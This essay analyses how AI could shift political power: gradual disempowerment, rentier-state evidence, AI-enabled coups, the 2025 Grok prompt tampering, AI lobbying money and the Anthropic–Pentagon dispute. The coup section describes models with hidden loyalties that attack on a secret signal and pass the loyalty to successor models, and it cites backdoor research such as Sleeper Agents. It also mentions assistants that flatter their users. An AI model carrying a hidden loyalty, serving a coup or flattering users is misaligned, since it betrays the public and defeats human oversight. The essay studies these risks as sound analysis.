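Uniformity also makes automated mistakes easier to repair. They spread further than human ones, but someone with enough power can reverse them everywhere at once. Robodebt applied one formula to everyone, so the government could identify the affected debts and cancel them all once it gave in. McMahon could likewise rule on the DEI cancellations together because officials had handled them in the same way.

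These advantages belong mainly to systems with fixed rules or a stable, testable model. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day, and its stated reason may not be what produced the answer. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT gave reasons for calling grants DEI simply because Fox seemed to want them.

AI can also help citizens by explaining a notice or drafting an appeal for someone who can't afford a lawyer. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the effort of writing an appeal used to keep appeals to a number staff could read. If agencies use AI to sort the extra appeals, they risk missing unusual ones, as they do with public comments.

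## What happens when governments and economies need people less

A family that wins its appeal against a benefits agency still depends on the government to obey the tribunal. Governments usually do, partly because the law requires it and partly because they need taxes, work and cooperation from the people they govern. If AI could supply most of what governments need, officials would have less reason to listen to the public, and people could slowly lose influence, which is known as gradual disempowerment. This was a specialist worry until recently, but CBS News brought it to a mass audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

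### The argument in six claims

The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly serve human preferences today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
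3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If several systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme case the ability to keep themselves alive.

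As with other systemic risks, this can happen without anyone trying to seize control. A company replaces staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors follow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave one earlier version of the idea in 2019, when he warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure.

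The first two claims describe the present and are fairly easy to accept. The argument depends most on the third, for which research on oil states offers some indirect evidence. The last two are forecasts.

### Influence that nobody has to exercise

If a government wants to close half its schools, voters can remove it at the next election, which is explicit control. But the finance ministry and employers may object long before then, because they will need today's pupils as taxpayers and workers. The children benefit even if nobody in the ministry or the companies cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this implicit influence because no society has ever been without it.

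Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies look after people for two reasons: people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power.

Explicit control also depends on implicit influence. Shoppers can only steer an economy if they have money, and most people get theirs from work. Elections only matter if leaders who lose them leave office, which they are more likely to do if they can't run the country without the people who voted them out. Citizens could therefore keep all their current legal rights but achieve less by using them.

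### What a state needs from its citizens

According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Most of the rest came from what people earned and spent. A government funded this way gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. If AI companies paid most of the tax, a new power station for a data centre might bring in more revenue than a new school.

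*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should start taxing AI use now, before they lose the incentive to spend the money on citizens. Such a tax would pay for services, but it would also make governments depend even less on taxing wages and more on AI companies. It would therefore need to come with some protection for how the money is spent.

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet government failed partly because their forces would not storm the Russian parliament. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum essay, adds that states with mass armies had to ask ordinary people to accept great danger, and those people demanded representation in return. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance reduce the number of people whose refusal could stop a government,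 though not to zero, since people must still maintain and supply the machines. The essay calls this argument the most speculative part of its case.

The law depends on people too. Legislators write it, officials apply it and judges interpret it, and each of them can object. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI what to legislate, how to draft it and what the existing law is. People would still formally be in charge, but if statutes became so long and intricate that only AI could follow them, legislators would be approving texts they could not check. In the humanities grants case, two officials with a chatbot could bypass the agency's acting chairman, which showed on a small scale how AI can reduce the need for cooperation.

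### What a general strike would threaten

Strikes show most clearly how being needed becomes bargaining power. A simple calculation gives the share of a country's tax base that a strike puts at risk:

*share of the tax base at risk = labour's share of output × share of workers who stop*

Labour now receives roughly 60% of output, the figure Kulveit and colleagues use. The table compares that with an imagined economy in which labour receives 10%.

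| Who stops work | Labour supplies 60% of output | Labour supplies 10% of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 60% | 10% |
| Half of workers | 30% | 5% |

A government facing the first column has to negotiate. In the second it could wait, and might even save money by not negotiating.

The example treats workers and machines as if each produced a separate part of output, but most machines need people to run them. A common textbook formula allows for this by multiplying the two: output = labour^a × capital^(1−a), where *a* is labour's share. If half of all workers stopped, output would fall by 34% when labour's share is 60% and by 7% when it is 10%, close to the figures in the table. But if everyone stopped, the formula would give zero output in both cases, because it assumes that production always needs some human labour.

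The calculation therefore depends heavily on whether any remaining jobs are indispensable. A few thousand grid engineers could have enormous leverage even in an economy where labour earned only 10% of income, but they might use it only for themselves.

The example also leaves out much of politics. Real strikes are rarely general, strikers run out of savings, and governments can ban strikes or break them. People also have power that doesn't depend on their jobs, because they can vote, protest or refuse to obey. The calculation covers only the leverage people have through their work, and shows how far it could shrink without any change in the law.

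### What oil states suggest

States that live on oil are the closest existing cases of governments that need little from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their income is a rent from owning a resource. In Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018), Cullen Hendrix sums up the theory about them as "no taxation, no representation". *The Intelligence Curse* applies this theory to AI, which also takes huge amounts of capital to develop, is likely to be controlled by a few companies and states, and could produce revenue without most of the population.

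Some of the best evidence comes from countries whose oil was running out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 producers with at least ten years of falling output. Ten years after their output peaked, 33 had become more democratic. That count may partly reflect a worldwide trend, so the comparison with other countries is more informative. After 15 years, the declining producers' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend, and by about 20 points among larger producers.

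Other researchers doubt that oil blocks democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data from 1800 to 2006 and found no such effect. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that this might be right for the years before the 1970s but not for later ones. They attributed the change to nationalization, which moved oil revenue from Western companies to governments. Hendrix doubts that nationalization is the whole explanation, because the effect grew stronger in the 1990s, when oil incomes were low, and he suggests the Cold War as an explanation instead. Researchers who later reanalyzed the data disagree about whether the effect holds even after 1980.

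However, *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, by Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei, found that oil exporters became more democratic after prices rose. It estimates that each extra percentage point of income growth from higher oil prices raised a country's democracy score by about 2 percentage points in the long run. A price rise makes many citizens richer, which may help democracy, but it also increases government revenue, so this finding is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory.

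Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled throughout by an autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. A similar measure for Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The token-tax paper is therefore wrong to list Oman among the states where oil has left most citizens in abject poverty. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such differences to whether rulers face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, people can be treated well without paying taxes, as long as the ruler has some other reason to fear them.

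Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a competent, largely honest civil service long before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

This would be good news for established democracies if AI worked exactly like oil, but Norway still needs its people, because oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue and Norwegians do most of the country's other work. No oil state has been able to replace its teachers, clerks and soldiers, so we can't learn from them what happens when a government can. The research is also mainly about whether dictatorships become democratic, and there is less evidence that oil breaks down established democracies.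 Oil states give some evidence that a government's sources of income affect how it treats people, but we can't use them to estimate how strong the effect of AI would be.

### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. By culture they mean the ideas, art, news and relationships through which people form their values. Beliefs that made people unable to feed or defend themselves have tended to die out along with the groups that held them. If AI produced what people need, a harmful ideology could survive much longer.

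Automation can weaken the public without anyone intending it. Suppose a large retailer automates most of its jobs. Its former staff have less money to spend or donate to political campaigns, and the government collects less tax from them. The retailer makes higher profits and spends some of them on lobbying and on AI-made media that present automation as inevitable. Voters who often hear this message come to accept it, so parliament relaxes the rules on automated firms and the next retailer automates faster.

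People could try to use their remaining power in one area to make up for losing it in another. For example, voters might demand that the state replace lost wages with a payment to everyone. That would help, but people would then depend on the state for their income as well as their rights. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar warns that people who have lost economic power are less able to resist other losses.

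Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that harms such as disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth could together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help.

Feedback can also preserve a good situation. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why three systems that currently serve people would not keep one another doing so. For instance, voters with money could fund independent media, and informed voters could protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition works against this, since firms and states that keep people in charge may fall behind. Nobody has measured which force is stronger. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the competitive pressure would at first come from other people,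 because workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before AI alone.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence falls, even if their lives improve. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure what they need. Here is how both could look in an economy that grows tenfold:

| | Total output | Workers' share | Workers' income |
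| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Relative loss only | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute loss | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

In the second row, workers are two thirds richer than before, but a strike by all of them would leave 90% of the tax base untouched. In the third row, they have a third of their old income and must compete with automated firms for land and energy, which may have become more expensive.

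Even relative disempowerment could damage democracy. People who live comfortably on payments that someone else can stop at will are like a slave with a kind master, because they depend on that person's goodwill. Their loss of power would also be easy to miss, since people living in comfort would report high satisfaction in surveys.

The extreme version of absolute disempowerment ends in extinction. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. This is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model, so it shows little more than how worried one specialist is.

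*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. People can therefore delegate a lot of authority to AI without being permanently disempowered, as long as they can still replace the system, overrule it or change the arrangement.

A government can gain control as citizens lose influence, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that everyone can lose control at once. It notes that three companies supplied 88% of the AI model use that businesses buy through direct software connections, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many organizations at the same time.

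### Can voters tax AI and share the proceeds?

The simplest answer to the argument is that people will still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could hold assets and bear liability, says that humans will go on electing representatives and regulating AI. It adds that taxing AI might do less economic damage than taxing people, who may respond by working less. Davidson thinks governments could easily take more than half of any income that AI earned. In the example above, a 50% tax on the 900 units that don't go to workers would raise 450, more than four times the output of the original economy.

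Kulveit replied to Davidson that legal power can become a formality. For example, British tax officials still collect money in the king's name, but the king has little say over how they collect it or how the government spends it. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history therefore supports Kulveit's claim that formal and real power can separate, but it does not suggest that this happens smoothly.

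Drago and Laine's more practical worry is that a country with high AI taxes could fall behind its rivals. This constrains small countries more than the few that host the leading companies. While elections still decide who governs, a majority whose wages are disappearing can vote to tax AI and will have a strong reason to do so. This objection is strongest early on, which is a reason to write the rules while governments still need workers.

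Spreading ownership of capital might protect people for longer than benefits that are voted on each year. Davidson points out that if AI systems cannot own property, all the income they produce goes to human owners, though at present mostly to a small number of them. He suggests that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them withdraw only the returns. Norway's fund gives an idea of the scale needed. At a 3% return, its $300,000 per person would pay about $9,000 a year, a substantial supplement but not enough to live on there.

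Ownership also depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a shareholder with no employable skills could not. Access is also a problem, since most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic when Davidson's critics answered him. These are reasons to design ownership carefully, but they don't show that broad ownership would fail.

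### Could people's own AI defend them?

Davidson also proposes giving everyone an AI that actively represents their political interests. It could read every bill, warn its user about bad ones and help people organize. Leaders would get honest warnings too, so they could see disempowerment coming and stop it. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) describes a modest test case. Small investors often don't vote at company meetings, and an AI that voted as they wished could give them more influence. The paper also warns that people who leave such decisions to AI may gradually stop understanding them.

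Kulveit replies that "aligned" leaves open whom the AI serves. A ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry, and officials would end up approving whatever it produced. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. The most popular commercial adviser may also be one that flatters its users instead of giving them bad news. Even a citizen whose excellent adviser explained exactly what the government was doing would still need leverage to make it stop.

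Davidson concludes that power would most likely end up with a small group of people. He guesses that, if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But when he tried to write the best case for gradual disempowerment, he found it more convincing than he expected. Whether a small group keeps power or everyone loses it matters greatly for humanity's long-term future but less for democracy, since most citizens would lose their influence either way. He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, though that is a separate dispute.

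### Would people accept it?

The sociological criticism is that people in these scenarios hardly react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He thinks they say too little about how people interpret AI, organize against it and fight over it. They also assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, although Europe, China and the United States have different laws, welfare systems and politics.

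He expects conflict. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could form a bloc to defend the companies, and people who lost their work or independence could form another to oppose them. The opposition might change the technology's course before the most advanced systems arrive. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes in the creative industries that demanded protection from AI.

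These examples make a passive slide into powerlessness look unlikely, but they also give some support to the opposing view. The Luddites' direct effect was short-lived, and Hollywood's writers won limits on AI in 2023 by withholding work that the studios needed, which is the kind of leverage Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed if it comes early, and Jedlička's account of people reacting to AI in advance makes early resistance more plausible. He accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and he does not estimate how likely the alternatives are.

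The criticism that the theory lacks mechanisms is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues explain why incentives could change, but not how far labour's share of income must fall before a government stops responding to its citizens, or how long elections and courts would keep constraining it. Without those details, almost any bad news about AI could be made to fit the theory.

### What would count as evidence

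Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with measures such as how much popular culture AI produces. Drago and Laine suggest watching public revenue, and say that a rich country is in trouble if its budget starts to look like an oil state's. These measures would show that people were becoming less necessary, but not that governments had started to neglect them, which is the disputed step in the argument.

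| | Would support the theory | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public spending | Revenue from AI rises, but the government cuts schools and health care | Services expand as the revenue grows |
| Elections | Large, lasting majorities fail to get AI taxed or restricted | Voters win such laws and officials enforce them |
| Work | Unions lose bargaining power as their industries automate | They keep winning concessions after most production is automated |
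| Reversal | Agencies can't take a task back because nobody knows how to do it | Agencies regularly drop AI systems and return decisions to people |

Some of these signs have other possible causes. Labour's share of income was already declining in much of the world before companies adopted generative AI, and governments cut school budgets for many reasons. A good test would compare places with similar institutions whose revenue shifts towards AI at different speeds, as researchers have done with oil. Those researchers still disagree despite having two centuries of data, so the first few years of data on AI revenue are unlikely to resolve the question.

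Whether a government can stop using an AI system is easier to observe, and governments can test it deliberately. Amsterdam gave a small example when it dropped its welfare-fraud system after the trial. An agency that has used AI for years could test whether it can still manage without AI by having its staff decide a sample of cases themselves.

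## How AI could concentrate power in a few hands

A leader or company could deliberately use AI to take or keep power, whereas gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to seek it. Tom Davidson, who considers deliberate use the more likely danger, set out the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

### Seizing power with fewer people

A coup normally needs many people. Soldiers have to take buildings, officers have to pass on orders, and clerks and engineers have to keep the country running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, as Soviet forces did in 1991, and each person the plotters approach might expose the plot. If AI could do this work, the plotters would no longer need these people to cooperate. They might not need to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

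Rulers already in power face a similar limit. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that rate, the United States would need almost 1.9 million, and the government would have to pay and trust them all.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove these limits. In one, AI openly obeys whoever runs an institution, so a president or general could replace soldiers and officials with systems that follow one person's orders. Governments could guard against this by requiring official AI to obey the law, buying it from several suppliers, and ensuring that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup. But in a crisis both sides usually claim to be acting lawfully. An AI that refuses unlawful orders must then judge between them or defer to someone who does, and whoever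 writes the rule it follows gains some power over the army.

A developer could also build a hidden loyalty into a model. Suppose the head of an AI company trains a model that behaves well in every test, and the army installs it in its drones. The drones then attack the government when they receive a secret signal. If AI by then does most of the work of building new models, the model could pass the loyalty on to its successors without any employee noticing.

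Parts of this are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues propose audits for hidden loyalties and tighter security around training. When Anthropic tested such audits in 2025, three of four teams found an objective that colleagues had hidden in a model. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, so an outside auditor would probably need much deeper access.

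The remaining danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next model. They could use it to plan strategy or break into computer systems while nobody else had a comparable system for defence. Davidson and colleagues propose limiting what insiders can do with such models and sharing the capabilities with several independent bodies. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that wider access makes powerful capabilities harder to monitor, so neither concentrating nor spreading them is automatically safe.

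Some governments protect themselves against coups by dividing their forces, for example by keeping a national guard separate from the army. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing AI systems would help only if no single group could block every way of recovering control. Three ministries might buy models from three companies, but if all three models run in one cloud company's data centres, that company could shut them all down.

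Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, and armies still depend on people. The practical lesson of the argument is that governments should write the rules of command before they automate, while they still employ people who could refuse to go along with bad ones.

### What an assistant says by default

Power can also concentrate without a coup. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, elected leaders who expand their own powers now erode democracy more often than classic coups do. Companies, too, can gain influence lawfully, for example by controlling what their AI assistants say.

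In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that it did so even when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with each question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

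xAI said someone had bypassed its review process to make the unauthorized change that led Grok to keep bringing up "white genocide", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised new checks but did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reported. In Bovens's terms, xAI gave an explanation, but no outside forum could question the company or impose consequences.

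People noticed the change because it was clumsy. A steady slant in an assistant's choice of facts would be much harder to spot. The small effect that Velez and colleagues measured came from occasional remarks, not slanted answers.

xAI later published Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders check one source of bias but not what a model has learned in training. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison showed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a disputed question. He found nothing in its prompt telling it to do so.

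### Election spending in 2026

AI companies and their investors can also try to influence who writes the rules. In the United States they do this partly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company supplied much of the money for the largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future. Its aims include blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The other main network, Public First, supports regulation, and Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026.

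The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis of federal records by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature, lost in June.

The networks were more cautious in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and held another $34 million in cash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

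These results suggest that AI money can't simply buy an election. But it may still deter legislators from regulating AI, since one who sees $21.3 million spent in a colleague's race may decide to avoid the issue. Election results wouldn't show that effect, so a better test would be whether legislators introduce fewer AI bills in states where the networks were active.

Voters also can't always see who is paying. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Lobbying is even harder to assess, because companies report how much they spend on it but not what their lobbyists said or whether that changed a legislator's mind.

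### Models that only insiders can use

Developers use their newest models internally before the public can, partly to test them. They may also have good reasons to delay a release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several government agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access.

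A staggered release of an AI model lets organizations repair their software before attackers get the same tool. It also lets a private company choose who gets a head start. The people the company leaves out can't easily judge that choice because they can't test the model. Audit and disclosure laws could give outsiders some of the information they would get from testing.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

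The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details a dispute over two limits on the use of Claude, which in 2026 tested how much power a government and an AI company have over each other. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

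Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can already buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI could piece these records together for the whole population, which no agency has the staff to do by hand.

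The department denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier having any say over these uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department before it acted that the company had no objection to that use.

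On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

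The department relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The table draws on the California order and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal test | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
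| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it | It shapes each new version through training |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin had strong evidence on that point. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while both limits were in force, and it kept negotiating after calling the company a threat. The appeals court's reasoning depends less on motive. A department that needs updated models must trust whoever trains them, even if that company means well.

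Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from building it into them.

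### Who should set the limits?

Citizens can vote out a president but not a company's chief executive. If suppliers could decide which lawful operations to support, a few executives would control part of the country's defence policy, and one of them might later use that power to protect the company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the practical argument that the military can't base its plans on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

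Anthropic replies that it was declining a sale, not giving orders. It offered to help the department switch to another supplier, and nobody disputes that the department may choose one. On this view, the government went too far by punishing the company for refusing.

Both arguments have force, but neither side is well placed to decide what surveillance Americans should live under. A company's limits are weak protection. Anthropic could not use technology to enforce its terms or see how the department used Claude, and the government needed only one rival willing to supply it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. But allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the executive to interpret the law for itself, often in secret, in areas where the law is out of date.

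Congress is better placed than suppliers or agencies to decide which kinds of surveillance to allow. It could define and ban certain kinds in a statute that would bind every supplier and agency, and courts could enforce it. Until then, a company that refuses to supply the government acts somewhat like an official who won't carry out an order. It has no authority to make policy, but it can delay a decision and make it public. A government that can punish any supplier for refusing removes one possible obstacle to a coup.

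### How well existing checks work

Many companies build advanced AI, and each has reason to expose or outdo the others. No company can easily dominate the rest while they remain closely matched. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a small lead could become proportionally larger if growth keeps accelerating, even if everyone follows the same growth path.

Suppose one company is a year ahead of another. If capacity doubles every year, the leader always has twice the follower's capacity. Suppose instead that growth speeds up, so that capacity is proportional to 1 ÷ (years left before growth hits a limit). The leader has 10 years left and the follower has 11.

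| Years from now | Leader's advantage with steady doubling | Leader's advantage with accelerating growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 9 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 9.9 | 2 times | 11 times |

The last row is as much a product of the formula as a forecast, since shortages of chips and electricity would slow real growth, and followers can copy the leader or hire its staff. But it shows why close competition today may not last. Competition also does little to restrain a government. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and because those vendors were willing to accept its terms, the department could avoid Anthropic's limits more easily.

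Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly solve the problem of exclusive access. The best trail the leading public models by only a few months. A developer can't withdraw or quietly change a copy that someone has already downloaded, so these models also protect users against a company that alters its assistant's default answers.

However, the gap that matters for a coup is between outsiders and people with access to the strongest internal models. If a company holds a model back for six months and open models trail its public ones by three months, outsiders using open models are nine months behind the company's insiders. Downloading a model's weights also doesn't give outsiders the chips to run millions of copies. An open model can have a hidden loyalty, though outsiders can at least examine the model. Because governments can use open models without a supplier's permission,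 these models limit the power of companies more than the power of the state.

Constitutional checks worked in 2026, but slowly and unevenly. Voters rejected many of the candidates AI money supported. Judge Lin forced the government to produce its reasons and then ruled against it, six months after Trump's order. A month later, another court upheld the department's exclusion under a different law. That pace may be adequate for disputes over contracts or campaign money, because a later court or legislature can still reverse the outcome. It would not be adequate against a group that could seize power in days, because judges and legislators rely on other people to enforce their decisions, and AI may have replaced those people. Protections such as command rules, audits and divided control would then have to be built into the AI systems beforehand.

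## Whether authority should pass to AI that decides better

A group could use AI to seize power, but people could also willingly give power to AI because they expect it to use that power better than they do. In a *handover*, people transfer final authority over social decisions to AI, which goes much further than having AI carry out a task. Some people in the AI industry expect a handover, and some recommend one. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued about it in public.

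### The argument from better decisions

The argument for a handover has a simple form:

1. AI will decide matters of life and death better than people can.
2. If people refuse the better decisions, some people will die who could have lived.
3. People should therefore yield authority to AI.

Supporters of passing authority to AI point to self-driving cars, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for Axios. They say that once statistics show automated cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars had half the death rate of human drivers, refusing them would mean about 20,000 more deaths a year than adopting them.

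The example supports using AI's decisions, but it doesn't support giving AI authority. A country can let AI do all its driving and still license the cars, set the speed limits and ban a model that proves dangerous. To justify giving AI authority, a supporter also has to show that people should give up the power to overrule it.

An AI that decides better than people should sometimes decide without human review. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 medical decisions and gets 10 wrong. The doctors who review them correct 8 of the mistakes but also overturn 20 decisions that were right. Their review raises the number of errors from 10 to 22, so patients would be safer without it. But a hospital that stops reviewing individual decisions can still measure the results and replace the system, which nobody could do once authority itself had passed to the AI.

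The writer Scott Alexander has defended handing authority over to AI. As Teslo (2026) reads him in *Handing over humanity*, he wants people to build a godlike AI and, once they are satisfied that it is fully aligned, tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish the AI's benevolence, and asks how the plan would obtain the consent of most of humanity. A few specialists would probably be the ones to judge whether the AI was aligned.

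For most public decisions, the claim that AI will decide better is also still a forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that we should not expect even human-level AI to produce a bureaucracy without people. But AI is improving quickly, so an answer to the argument for giving it authority should hold even if the forecast comes true.

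### When people disagree about the aim

The passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, and nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad, so researchers can show that one driver is better than another by counting crashes. Many public decisions have no such agreed measure, including some about life and death. A speed limit of 20 miles an hour on every road would save many lives, but few people want one because they also value their time.

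Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes, and an AI predicts the results of both perfectly.

| Programme | Lives saved | Extra years per person | Total years gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart treatment for older patients | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| Intensive care for newborns | 20 | 75 | 1,500 |

The heart treatment saves five times as many people, while the newborn care adds nearly twice as many years of life. Some voters might prefer whichever programme helps the poorer region. Better predictions would not settle the choice, because people disagree about what to count.
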